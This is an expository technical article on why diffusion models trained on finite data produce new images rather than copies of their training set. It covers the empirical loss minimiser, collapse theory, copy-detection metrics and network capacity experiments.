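# Why diffusion models trained on finite data generalise instead of memorising

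## What does a diffusion model learn, and what counts as memorising?

A diffusion model is a generative model, a program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, to produce new ones that look as if they came from the same source. Researchers use diffusion models for images, audio, video and scientific data. Training adds random noise to the examples and fits a neural network to remove it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until an image emerges, which takes dozens or hundreds of steps.

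That description does not explain why the result should be a new image. For any finite set of examples, a known formula gives the function that removes the noise with the smallest possible average error, and generating with that function returns only the examples. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, generated images with the formula and got replicas of training images. They also trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small colour photographs, and found no copies among 10,000 generated images at any point in training. The network must therefore differ from the best solution to its training problem, and this difference allows it to generate new images.

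### Adding noise and taking it away

Papers write the procedure in several notations, which Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show to be equivalent. The plainest version comes from Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. Take a clean example y (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and add independent Gaussian noise n to every coordinate:

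x = y + n,  n ~ N(0, σ²I)

The standard deviation σ is the *noise level*. A small σ makes the image grainy. Once σ is much larger than the spread of the data, x looks like pure noise. Karras and colleagues let σ range from 0.002 to 80, for data with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A *denoiser* D(x, σ) is a function that takes the noisy point and the noise level and estimates the clean example. In each training step a computer picks some examples, picks noise levels, adds the noise, runs the network, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error ‖D(x, σ) − y‖². The error cannot reach zero, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the candidates, each weighted by its probability given x:

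D(x, σ) = E[y | x]

At high noise, almost every image is a candidate, so the average is a blur close to the mean of the whole dataset. As the noise decreases, only a few candidates remain and the estimate becomes sharp.

This average also gives the direction in which noisy data become more probable. Write p_σ for the probability density of the noisy points at level σ. The *score* is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_σ(x), an arrow at each point x towards regions of higher density. Tweedie's formula connects the score to the best denoiser:

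∇ log p_σ(x) = (D(x, σ) − x)/σ²

*When Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) traces the identity to statistical work by Robbins (1956), Miyasawa (1961) and Stein (1981). *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) sets out the following proof in nearly the same notation. The noisy density is a mixture of Gaussians, p_σ(x) = ∫ p(y) g_σ(x − y) dy, where p is the density of the clean data and g_σ is the Gaussian density of the noise. Differentiating g_σ(x − y) with respect to x multiplies it by (y − x)/σ², so the gradient of p_σ is the same integral with that factor included. Dividing by p_σ(x) gives the score, ∇ log p_σ(x), as the average of (y − x)/σ² over the clean examples y that could have produced x, which equals (E[y | x] − x)/σ². A network that has learned to denoise by squared error has therefore also learned the score, without computing a density.

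Sampling puts the score to work. Start from a random point of pure noise at the largest σ, and lower σ to zero while x follows the equation

dx/dσ = (x − D(x, σ))/σ

If D is the exact conditional average, points that follow this equation have the distribution p_σ at every noise level on the way down, and so they arrive distributed like the clean data. A computer has to take finite steps. In the simplest scheme, lowering the noise from σ to σ′ replaces x by

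x′ = (σ′/σ) x + (1 − σ′/σ) D(x, σ)

Halving the noise level thus moves the point halfway towards the denoiser's current estimate, and a last step to σ′ = 0 lands exactly on the estimate. With a more accurate stepping rule, Karras and colleagues needed 35 network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image. Other samplers add fresh noise during sampling, which in theory leaves the final distribution unchanged. In the deterministic scheme, the finished image is the denoiser's output at a low noise level, so whether a model copies training images depends on what its denoiser returns at that level.

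### Two losses that look alike

The derivation above took the average over all clean images that the source could produce. Call that source the true distribution, p. The loss that one would like to minimise at each noise level is

L(D) = E over y from p, and over n, of ‖D(y + n, σ) − y‖²

Its minimiser gives the *population score*, the score of the noisy version of the true distribution. But nobody has p. What a developer has is N training examples y₁, …, y_N, and training minimises the average over those:

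L_N(D) = (1/N) Σᵢ E over n of ‖D(yᵢ + n, σ) − yᵢ‖²

L_N is an unbiased estimate of L for a denoiser fixed in advance, but not for one chosen by minimising L_N. L_N is exactly the loss L for a source that produces only the N training examples, each with probability 1/N. The derivation therefore applies to that source too, including the guarantee that sampling ends in its distribution. The minimiser of L_N among all functions is the *empirical minimiser*, and its score is the *empirical score*. In *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) prove that the deterministic sampler leads to memorisation when it uses the empirical minimiser.

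A real network can represent only some functions. The set of functions it can represent as its parameters vary is its *hypothesis class*. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) restrict the training problem to this class. Gu and colleagues point out two reasons a network may not reach the empirical minimiser. The minimiser may lie outside the hypothesis class. Even if it lies inside, the optimisation may not find it, because the loss is a non-convex function of the parameters with many local minima.

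Failing to reach the minimum of the training loss would normally count as a defect. In supervised learning, where a network predicts a label from an input, developers often train until the network fits every training label, and it still predicts well on new inputs. Theorists call this *benign overfitting*. It is possible because the training loss constrains the function only at the N training inputs. Infinitely many functions fit those points, and training tends to find one that also behaves sensibly between them.

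In denoising, by contrast, the loss L_N has only one minimiser, and sampling with it reproduces the training examples. This is because Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so every point x is a possible noisy version of every training example, and L_N constrains D at every point of space. The position paper *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) is based on this contrast. A supervised model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well, whereas a diffusion model that fully memorises its training data cannot generate anything new. An explanation of why diffusion models generalise must therefore account for why training does not end at the minimiser of L_N, which the theory of benign overfitting does not try to do.

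### What counts as a copy

A model generalises if it has both of the properties that Marion and Wu separate: *novelty*, the absence of copies of training data, and *fidelity*, the closeness of the generated distribution to the true one. A program that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, so avoiding copies is not enough. High fidelity is not enough either, because a program can achieve it by replaying its training set. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) counts diversity as a third property. Marion and Wu's definition of fidelity already covers it, since a model that draws one excellent face over and over does not match the distribution of faces.

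Memorisation, then, is the generation of near-copies, and somebody has to decide how near. The most common rule in this literature compares distances. For a generated image x, find the nearest training image x₍₁₎ and the second-nearest x₍₂₎, by Euclidean distance between pixel values, and call x a copy if

‖x − x₍₁₎‖ / ‖x − x₍₂₎‖ < 1/3

The ratio avoids a problem with using a fixed distance. A smooth, pale image lies close to many others without copying any of them, so a fixed distance can make it look like a copy, but its ratio stays near 1. Gu and colleagues take the rule from Yoon and colleagues, who chose 1/3 because it agreed with human judgement. When Gu and colleagues trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 92% of the samples were copies by this rule, compared with 9% when they trained on 5,000. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) still uses the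 rule and notes that a sample can satisfy it without being identical to a training image.

The rule misses a copy when the training set holds two near-identical versions of the picture, because the copy is close to both and the ratio is not small. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a copyrighted cartoon character in a new place in the frame, which pixel distance also misses. The resulting percentage counts copied samples, but the number of training images copied can be much smaller. In one of the models described below, 401 of 500 samples were copies, but of only 128 different images.

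Researchers detect shifted or recoloured copies by comparing images in a feature space. SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), for example, is a network trained to convert an image into a list of 512 numbers that change little under crops, flips and colour shifts. Marion and Wu count a generated image as a copy when the cosine similarity between its list and that of some training image exceeds 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. This threshold suits varied photographs but was too low for the embryo pictures in *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), which all resemble each other, so the researchers raised it to 0.85 after inspecting examples. Even a threshold of 0.85 would still count some distinct images as copies. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset cleaned with SSCD, reports similarities of 0.91 and 0.92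 between images that share a template but contain entirely different data and titles.

In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) object that thresholds of this kind come without an error rate, which would tell us how often a model that copies nothing crosses them anyway. An older test, from Meehan and colleagues (2020) in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, tried to address this by checking whether generated images lie closer to the training set than held-out images do, where held-out images are real ones not used in training. Majhi and Bagchi show that this test can mislead, using training points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian and a "model" that samples from a narrower Gaussian and never had access to those points. The model's samples sit near the centre, and hence near every real point, so the test reported copying with great confidence.

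They propose pooling equal numbers of training and held-out images, shuffling the labels many times, and checking whether the samples resemble the actual training images more than they resemble a random half of the pool. In the earlier example, this gave a p-value of 0.91, which is no evidence of copying. They then ran both tests on small image generators after measuring how much each one copied by counting near-duplicates. Both tests flagged all four models that copied heavily. Of the 24 generators that reproduced almost nothing, the older test flagged ten. The shuffling test flagged none when it used a count of near-duplicates, but seven when it used a looser statistic, the share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image. Samples from those seven did tend to be closer to the training images, without reproducing them, and whether that counts as memorisation depends on the definition.

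The choice of rule for deciding what counts as a copy hardly matters for the large effects in most experiments on small datasets, where the copy rate goes from zero to more than 90 per cent. Gu and colleagues repeated their comparisons using plain distance to the nearest training image and reached the same conclusions. The choice matters a good deal when the copy rate is only one or two per cent, and a rate that low means little without a comparison against held-out images.

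### Why FID barely registers copying

Fidelity needs its own measure, and the usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes two sets of images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the resulting features. For generated images g and reference images r,

FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_gΣ_r)^{1/2})

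where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower is better. On CIFAR-10 the standard practice takes the training set as the reference, and Jiralerspong and colleagues describe what follows for a "copycat" that outputs training images: a perfect score of 0.

An obvious repair is to use held-out test images as the reference. It does not help much. Jiralerspong and colleagues found that the copycat still beat the best models of the time, in a comparison that used features from DINOv2, a newer network, in place of Inception. The reason is that the training and test sets are both samples from the same distribution. Measured from the test set, a large set of copied training images and the output of a perfect generator are the same sort of thing, namely genuine images chosen independently of the test set. Marion and Wu put the point as a triangle inequality, which holds here for the square root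 of FID:

|√FID(g, train) − √FID(g, test)| ≤ √FID(train, test)

The right-hand side is small, so the two distances cannot differ much, whatever the model does. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the two stayed nearly equal throughout training, even as the models went from generating novel images to copying training images. By contrast, the denoising losses on training and test images separate when memorisation sets in, but the test loss is a poor guide to how good the generated images look.

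FID can even improve when a model copies more. Gu and colleagues measured FID against the training set and found that settings with more copying tended to have lower FID. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) reports the same pattern in a large public competition, where FID and the distance to the nearest training image had a correlation above 0.95 across 500 legitimate entries. A falling FID can therefore reflect either better image generation or more copying. Distinguishing between them requires a copy rate for the same samples, so Bonnaire and colleagues track both FID and the copy rate during training.

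## Why does the exact minimiser of the training loss reproduce the training data?

The training loss L_N is an average of squared errors, which makes its minimiser easy to write down. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) derives it by setting a gradient to zero at each noisy point. Fix a noise level. The loss picks an example yᵢ and adds noise, which lands it at some point x with density g_σ(x − yᵢ). Written as an integral over the landing point, the loss is

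L_N(D) = ∫ (1/N) Σᵢ g_σ(x − yᵢ) ‖D(x, σ) − yᵢ‖² dx

At each x, the integrand depends on the denoiser only through its value at that x. If D may be any function at all, its value at one point places no restriction on its value at another, so one can minimise the integrand separately at every point. (A network cannot do this, because changing one parameter changes its output at many points at once.) What remains at each x is to choose one vector D with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the N examples. The gradient of that sum is proportional to Σᵢ g_σ(x − yᵢ)(D − yᵢ), which vanishes when D is the weighted mean of the examples:

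D_N(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ,  wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/2σ²)

This is the empirical minimiser, which *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) also presents as the unique global minimum. The weights are positive and sum to one. By Bayes' rule, wᵢ is the probability that the noisy point x started out as example i, if every example was equally likely to be the source. In practice, training covers many noise levels and gives some more weight in the loss. Baptista and colleagues show that the minimiser is the same for any such weighting, because the loss can be minimised separately at each noise level, just as it can at each point.

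Even D_N does not bring the loss to zero. Expanding the square around the weighted mean splits the loss into two parts, with both averages taken over the noisy training points:

L_N(D) = E ‖D(x, σ) − D_N(x, σ)‖² + E [ Σᵢ wᵢ ‖yᵢ − D_N(x, σ)‖² ]

The second part measures how spread out the possible sources of x are. It does not involve D, so no choice of denoiser can reduce it. Baptista and colleagues obtain the same constant when the loss is written in terms of scores.

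A network's loss exceeds the minimum by exactly its mean squared distance from D_N, so every reduction in the loss brings the network closer to D_N on average. But this average is over noisy training points, which lie close to the training examples when the noise is low. At low noise, a network can therefore differ a lot from D_N between examples with almost no increase in its loss.

### Two examples on a line

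The smallest interesting case has two training examples, at −1 and +1. The ratio of their weights is exp(−2x/σ²), and the formula reduces to

D_N(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²)

At x = 0.3 and σ² = 1, the estimate is 0.29. With this much noise, the point could easily have come from either +1 or −1, so D_N gives substantial weight to both. At the same x with σ² = 0.1, the estimate is 0.995. The noise would have had to move the point more than four standard deviations from −1, so nearly all the weight is on +1.

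The minimum loss likewise falls as the noise decreases, from close to 1, the variance of the data, when the noise is very large, to about 0.45 at σ² = 1 and 0.0024 at σ² = 0.1. The minimising function also becomes steeper, since its slope at x = 0 is 1/σ². At σ = 0.1, it rises from −0.96 at x = −0.02 to 0.96 at x = 0.02.

An example sampling path starts at x = 0.3 with σ = 1. Each step halves the noise level and moves the point halfway to the current estimate.

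| σ | x | D_N(x, σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.291 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.828 |
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 1.000 |
| 0.125 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| 0.0625 | 0.890 | 1.000 |

The point hardly moves at first. By σ = 0.25 the estimate is +1 to many decimal places, and from then on every step halves the point's remaining distance to +1. The path ends at +1, which is a training example.

Every other nonzero starting point also leads to one of the two training examples. The sampling equation implies that x/σ changes with σ at the rate −D_N/σ². If x is positive, so is D_N, and x/σ grows as σ falls. As σ approaches zero, x/σ² then grows without limit, tanh(x/σ²) tends to 1, and the path goes to +1. By symmetry, a negative start goes to −1. Only a path that starts at exactly zero stays there. Smoothing this tanh into a gentler step could let the sampler stop between the two examples.

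### Each example collects the paths in its region

With more examples in more dimensions, the nearest example plays the role that the sign of x played on the line. Each training example has a region, called its *Voronoi cell*, containing the points closer to it than to any other example. Baptista and colleagues study the deterministic sampler with the empirical minimiser, assuming that no two training examples coincide. They prove that the path from any starting point stays bounded and, as σ goes to zero, can accumulate only at training examples or on the boundaries between cells. If it accumulates anywhere inside a cell, the whole path converges to that cell's example, and its distance from the example shrinks at least as fast as a constant times σ.

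The proof replaces the noise level with the clock s = −ln σ, which runs to infinity as σ goes to zero. The sampling equation becomes

dx/ds = D_N(x, σ) − x

so the point always moves towards the current estimate. Because D_N is an average of training examples, it cannot pull the path far away from them. Every path eventually enters, and stays in, any ball around the origin that is slightly larger than needed to hold all the examples.

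Now suppose that x lies in the region of example k with some margin δ, meaning that its squared distance to every other example exceeds its squared distance to yₖ by more than δ². The formula for the weights then gives, for every other example i,

wᵢ/wₖ < exp(−δ²/2σ²)

With 50,000 examples, those other than yₖ together hold less than one per cent of the weight once σ is below about 0.18δ. This threshold depends only weakly on the number of examples, through its logarithm. Below it, the estimate D_N is almost exactly yₖ. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes sampling in this limit as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training data.

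The points with margin δ form a convex set around yₖ. On the edge of this set, the direction of motion points almost straight at yₖ, and therefore inwards, so a path that is inside the set at low enough noise cannot leave. The path's equation is then close to dx/ds = yₖ − x, whose solution has a distance from yₖ that shrinks in proportion to e^(−s), which equals σ.

Baptista and colleagues computed paths for 20 examples drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian. The paths first moved towards the bulk of the data and then turned, sometimes sharply, towards a single example. Another 30 paths all converged at the predicted rate, regardless of where they started. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) independently describes similar behaviour in flow matching, a close relative of diffusion models whose sampling equation becomes the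 one above after a change of variables. It describes a path as moving towards the mean of the data, then towards a local cluster, and finally to a point of the dataset.

The boundaries are an exception. Suppose the training set has two examples in the plane, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a path starts on the vertical axis. Both weights are one half everywhere on that axis, so the estimate is always the origin. The path runs straight along the axis and ends at the origin, which is the average of the two examples and is not in the training set. Baptista and colleagues conjecture that a random Gaussian starting point leads to such an ending with probability zero, and their computed paths are consistent with this. Wan and colleagues report a convergence result for almost every starting point.

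The conjecture also follows from the exactness of the sampler. If the starting points have the distribution of the noisy training data at the largest σ, then at each lower noise level the moving points have the distribution of the noisy training data at that level. When σ is tiny, nearly all of them must therefore lie very close to a training example. A path that ends on a boundary eventually stays at least about half the smallest gap between examples away from every example, so such paths must have probability zero. The same is true when the starting points are pure Gaussian noise, because both starting distributions have positive density everywhere and therefore assign probability zero to the same sets.

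The theorem covers only the deterministic sampler. Samplers that add fresh noise also end on the training examples if run exactly, because they pass through the same distributions at every noise level. Stopping at a small positive σ doesn't prevent this, since the result is a training example plus a little noise. Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing samples from the exact empirical score with randomly chosen training images to which they added slight Gaussian noise. The two sets looked very similar, and the samples still depended strongly on the training images when they varied the stopping point.

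### How early a path commits

The theorem describes what happens as σ goes to zero. If a path became tied to one example only at the very end, the empirical minimiser might still do most of the work of a good generative model. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, calculated when the commitment happens for high-dimensional data. Let d be the dimension, that is, the number of pixel values in an image. They let d and N grow together with ln N/d held fixed, and took data from two Gaussian clusters, each with standard deviation s in every direction. Their notation shrinks the image while adding noise. Converted to the noise level σ, their result is that paths commit to a single training example at

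σ_C = s / √(N^(2/d) − 1)

They call this event *collapse*. To see where the formula comes from, take a noisy version x of example 1 and compare the terms in the denominator of the weights. The term for example 1 is exp(−‖x − y₁‖²/2σ²), which in high dimension is close to e^(−d/2), because the squared length of the noise is close to dσ². Each of the other examples in the same cluster contributes on average a much smaller term, e^(−d/2)(1 + s²/σ²)^(−d/2), but there are about N of them. (The other cluster is too far away to matter.) Example 1 therefore dominates when

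N < (1 + s²/σ²)^(d/2)

and solving for σ gives σ_C. The averages need care, because a few unusually near examples can dominate a sum of exponentials, and the central limit theorem does not apply. Biroli and colleagues handle this with the random energy model, which physicists devised to study glass.

A more general criterion, based on volumes, applies to data of any shape. Noise spreads points over a thin shell around each of the N training examples. At low noise the shells are separate and cover only a small part of the region where noisy versions of the true data would lie. Collapse begins at the noise level where the total volume of the shells equals the volume of that region. Taking logarithms shows that this is also the point where a noisy image contains ln N units of information about the clean image behind it, just enough to single out one of N candidates.

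Identifying one image among the 50,000 of CIFAR-10 takes less than 16 bits. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a tiny fraction of a bit from each is enough. If the images were Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, the formula would predict collapse at a noise level about 12 times the standard deviation of the data, when a person would see only noise. Delaying collapse until the noise had fallen to the data's own standard deviation would take 2^1536 training images, a number with 463 digits. The required N grows exponentially with the dimension, so collecting more images cannot stop the empirical minimiser from reproducing the training data.

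Real images vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the number of training examples required. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) finds that for data on a lower-dimensional surface, this number must grow exponentially with the dimension of the surface, not with the number of pixels. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) also finds an exponential requirement for data made of discrete symbols. Biroli and colleagues say their derivation has the rigour of theoretical physics, not of a mathematical proof.

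Biroli and colleagues find that, above the collapse noise level, the noisy training data and the noisy true distribution agree to leading order at typical noisy points, so the empirical minimiser does not yet reproduce individual training examples. They also identify an earlier event, *speciation*, when a path settles into a broad class, such as horses rather than cars. This happens when σ is about equal to the standard deviation of the data in their most variable direction. In their two-cluster model, paths first settle into a class, then develop features typical of that class, and only then fall towards one training example. They therefore warn that regularisation, which helps to prevent collapse, could do harm at high noise, where an inaccurate score might produce realistic images with the classes in the wrong proportions.

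They tested the collapse prediction with networks of 25.7 million parameters. One training set had 2,000 ImageNet pictures of lesser pandas and seashores, at two resolutions, and another had 200 LSUN photographs of churches and conference rooms. The sets had to be small because with more images the networks could not represent the steep score at low noise. They copied a partly denoised image at a chosen noise level, then finished denoising the two copies with separate random noise. The copies ended on different training images if they were made early in the denoising, and on the same one if they were made late. The noise level at which this changed matched the level at which a path last switched its nearest training image, and both agreed well with the volume criterion's prediction.

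When trained on 40,000 LSUN photographs instead of 200, the same kind of network generated new images. The collapse formula does not explain this change. Since 40,000 is the square of 200, ln N only doubles, and for Gaussian data of this dimension (12,288) σ_C would fall by a factor of about 1.4. The exact minimiser would still have collapsed onto training images at a high noise level, so the network must have learned something other than the exact minimiser. Bonnaire and colleagues note more generally that in many applications copying disappears long before N is exponentially large in the dimension.

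### Captions and other conditions

Many diffusion models generate an image to match a condition c, such as a caption, a class label or a measurement. The training data are then pairs (yᵢ, cᵢ), and the denoiser takes c as a third input. The derivation is the same, except that the loss at condition c involves only the examples with that condition. The minimiser D_N(x, σ, c) is therefore the weighted average of those examples, with weights that sum to one.

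In CIFAR-10, each of the ten class labels covers 5,000 training images, so sampling with the label "horse" returns one of the 5,000 training horses. Many captions, however, occur only once in a dataset. For such a caption, the minimiser has only one image to average over, so it returns that image for every x and every noise level. Sampling with the caption therefore reproduces its training image in one step, from any starting noise. If every caption in the dataset is unique, the lowest possible loss is zero, because each noisy image has only one possible source.

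For a condition c that is absent from the training data, the minimiser is undefined, because no term of the loss involves that value of c and every output gives the same loss. Baptista and colleagues conclude that how a real model behaves on new conditions depends entirely on how smoothly its class of functions varies with c, and they suggest penalising sharp variation as future work. The condition is like the input in supervised learning in this respect, since the loss constrains the network only at values in the training data.

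## When does a trained network come close to that minimiser?

The convergence theorem concerns a formula, but developers train networks. To conclude that a trained network will also copy its data, one needs two further premises:

1. The network's hypothesis class contains the empirical minimiser, or a function close enough to it to produce copies.
2. Training finds such a function.

A network memorises if its function class contains the minimiser and training reaches it. Preventing either condition may therefore prevent copying. A developer can choose a class that excludes steep functions, or penalise steep functions during training. Alternatively, the class may contain the minimiser but training may end at a smoother function. For example, *Taking a Big Step* (2025) proves that, for a simple two-layer network, stochastic gradient descent cannot settle at a solution with low training loss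 unless the learning rate, which scales each adjustment of the parameters, is small.

If a premise of the argument is false, we lose one reason to expect copying, but that doesn't mean the network will generalise. It may still copy its training data, or it may produce useless samples.

### How close is close enough?

A network can copy training images without being very accurate. Let Δ be the distance from a training image yᵢ to the nearest other training image. A generated image less than Δ/4 from yᵢ is more than 3Δ/4 from every other training image, so it counts as a copy under the 1/3 rule. The sampler's final output is the denoiser's estimate, so the network copies yᵢ whenever its estimates along the path settle within Δ/4 of yᵢ, even if it matches the minimiser poorly elsewhere.

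The steepest parts of the minimiser hardly matter at the lowest noise levels. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the greatest slope of the empirical score grows as 1/σ⁴ when the noise is low. In the earlier case of two examples at −1 and +1, the denoiser's slope at the midpoint is 1/σ², or 250,000 at σ = 0.002. A network would struggle to match that slope. But at this noise level the midpoint is 500 standard deviations from either example, so noisy training points do not land there, and sampling paths leave the area at much higher noise levels.

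In terms of the training loss, however, "close" is a demanding condition, because at low noise a perfect generaliser also comes close to the minimum. Suppose the data come from a Gaussian cluster with mean μ and standard deviation s in every direction. The population denoiser is then

D(x, σ) = μ + (s²/(s² + σ²)) (x − μ)

At low noise it leaves x almost where it is. The empirical minimiser instead returns yᵢ for nearly every x that came from yᵢ. Substituting x = yᵢ + n, the two estimates differ by (s²n − σ²(yᵢ − μ))/(s² + σ²), and the expected squared length of this difference is

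d s²σ²/(s² + σ²)

where d is the number of pixel values. This is how far the population denoiser's training loss lies above the minimum. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, prove the same leading term for data from several well-separated clusters, provided that N grows no faster than a power of d.

With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, the excess is 0.0025 per pixel value, or one per cent of the data variance. A network with that much excess loss could be partly copying its training data, or it could have learned the true distribution perfectly. The gap is much larger when measured as a squared score error. This is the squared denoiser error divided by σ⁴, or about d/σ² over all d pixel values, which grows without limit as the noise falls. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* proves a lower bound of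 this order for mixtures of well-separated clusters. Calling a network "near the minimum" therefore means little without the noise level and the units.

In the example above, a small change in x moves the population denoiser's estimate by 99 per cent of that change but does not move the minimiser's estimate at all. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) describes the minimiser's score as pulling straight back to a training example, but only within about σ of it, and the population score as smooth in that region. To memorise the whole dataset, a network has to learn one such local pattern for every training example.

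### Missing the minimiser does not prevent copying

Buchanan and colleagues construct a function that is far from the minimiser and still produces only copies. They take the formula for the empirical minimiser and include only M of the N training examples. This *partially memorising* denoiser is the exact minimiser for a smaller dataset, so sampling with it returns those M examples. But when it receives a noisy version of one of the other N − M images, it returns the wrong image. Buchanan and colleagues show that its training loss exceeds the minimum by about

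C (1 − M/N) d s²

with C between 1 and 2. The reason is that two independent images from the same cluster are a squared distance of about 2ds² apart, while an average of many images from the cluster is only about ds² from any other member. With M = N/2, this excess is at least half the total variance within the cluster. No one would call such a denoiser close to the minimiser, yet all its samples are copies.

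A learned score close to the population score does not guarantee new images either. Much of the theory of diffusion models rests on the result that the generated distribution is close to the true one if the learned score has a small average squared error relative to the population score. In *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, Li, Chen and Li apply this result to the empirical score. At a fixed noise level, the empirical score approaches the population score as N grows, because it replaces the integrals in the population score with averages over the training examples. For data in a bounded region, they prove that the average error over all noise levels above a chosen floor σ is small with high probability once N exceeds a number that grows exponentially in d/σ². In a test on a two-dimensional Gaussian, the squared error fell roughly as 1/N.

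The guarantee then applies, and the generated distribution is close to the true one with a little noise added. But each sample is still only a training example with noise added, as it is whenever the empirical score is used for sampling.

In this counterexample, a sampler that stops at the floor produces output with almost the same distribution as fresh, slightly noisy data. For a given training set, any copy test would therefore flag the two at similar rates. Copying becomes detectable only when the sampler goes below the floor, where the error bound no longer holds. A small score error above some noise level therefore does not determine what happens below it. The theorem also requires an N far larger than any image dataset, so it does not describe an ordinary trained network. It does show that bounding a network's average score error is not enough to prove that the network generalises.

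### Can a finite network represent the minimiser?

The formula for the minimiser is already a small network. In the exponent of each weight, ‖x − yᵢ‖² expands to ‖x‖² − 2x·yᵢ + ‖yᵢ‖², and the ‖x‖² term cancels because it is the same for every example. This leaves

D_N(x, σ) = Σᵢ softmaxᵢ((x·yᵢ − ‖yᵢ‖²/2)/σ²) yᵢ

where softmax is the standard operation that exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each by the total. A linear layer computes the N products x·yᵢ, a softmax turns them into weights, and a second linear layer averages the images. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer network, has the same form. The parameters are just the training images: 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million numbers, for CIFAR-10. Networks of that size are common.

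Most image diffusion models do not have a layer with one unit per training image, so they would have to approximate the formula in another way. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* studies this approximation for ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with the function max(0, z). For a fixed dimension, it constructs a network that approximates the empirical score to any chosen accuracy with a number of parameters roughly proportional to N. For the population score of a smooth distribution, the number of parameters does not depend on N.

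The theorem gives network sizes that are sufficient but does not prove that smaller networks fail, so it does not establish the separation the paper describes between a large network for copying and a compact one for generalising. The "compact" network has about ε^(−d/2β) parameters, where ε is the permitted error, d is the data dimension and β measures the smoothness of the density. With ε = 0.1, β = 2 and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, that is 10^768 parameters. The comparison favours the population score when N grows and everything else stays fixed, but someone training on CIFAR-10 has a fixed set of 50,000 images.

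Counting the bits a network must store gives a rougher but more useful idea of how hard memorisation is. Gu and colleagues point out that a classifier with fewer than 25 million parameters can memorise the labels of nearly all 1.28 million ImageNet images, whereas a diffusion model with 56 million did not memorise the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. A label chosen from 1,000 classes takes at most ten bits, so the classifier had to store about 13 million bits. The CIFAR-10 images take up 1.2 billion bits uncompressed, almost a hundred times as many. Storing near-copies of the images would take fewer bits, but still far more than storing the labels.

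A network's architecture, as well as its size, restricts the functions it can represent. Typical convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, and each output pixel depends mainly on nearby input pixels. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) examines such constraints as reasons why a network cannot learn the minimiser.

### How many images can a network copy?

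The early experiments varied the size of the network and of the training set and counted how many samples were copies of training images. In the 2023 workshop paper *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*, Yoon and colleagues proposed that diffusion models generalise when the training set is large and the network comparatively narrow. Gu and colleagues then located the change from memorising to generalising by measuring *effective model memorisation*, the largest training set for which at least 90 per cent of the samples are copies. They trained U-Nets, the standard convolutional networks for image diffusion, on subsets of CIFAR-10 for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set), ten times as long as usual.

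| Network and images | Largest training set with 90% copies |
|---|---|
| Standard network, 32×32 pixels | about 1,000 |
| Standard network, 16×16 pixels | just over 4,000 |
| Standard network, 8×8 pixels | about 8,000 |
| 2.5 times as wide (219 million parameters), 32×32 | about 5,000 |
| 6 times as many blocks per resolution (138 million parameters), 32×32 | 1,000 to 2,000 |

The first two rows suggest a storage limit, since 1,000 images at full resolution and 4,000 images at 16×16 both contain about 3.1 million pixel values. But at 8×8 the total is only 1.5 million, so a fixed limit on pixel values does not fit exactly.

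The number of parameters is a poor predictor of the threshold. Widening the network raised the threshold steadily, but deepening it helped only up to six blocks per resolution, after which the threshold fell. The widest network had about 44,000 parameters for each image it could copy, or 14 per pixel value, whereas the softmax formula needs one per pixel value. The deepest network needed at least 69,000 per image. Adding layers should not make a network less able to represent a function, so the decline with depth is probably a failure of training. Gu and colleagues report that still deeper networks may fail to train at all.

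Their thresholds therefore combine the two premises, because a network that does not copy 5,000 images after 40,000 epochs may be unable to represent the copying function, or training may not have reached it yet.

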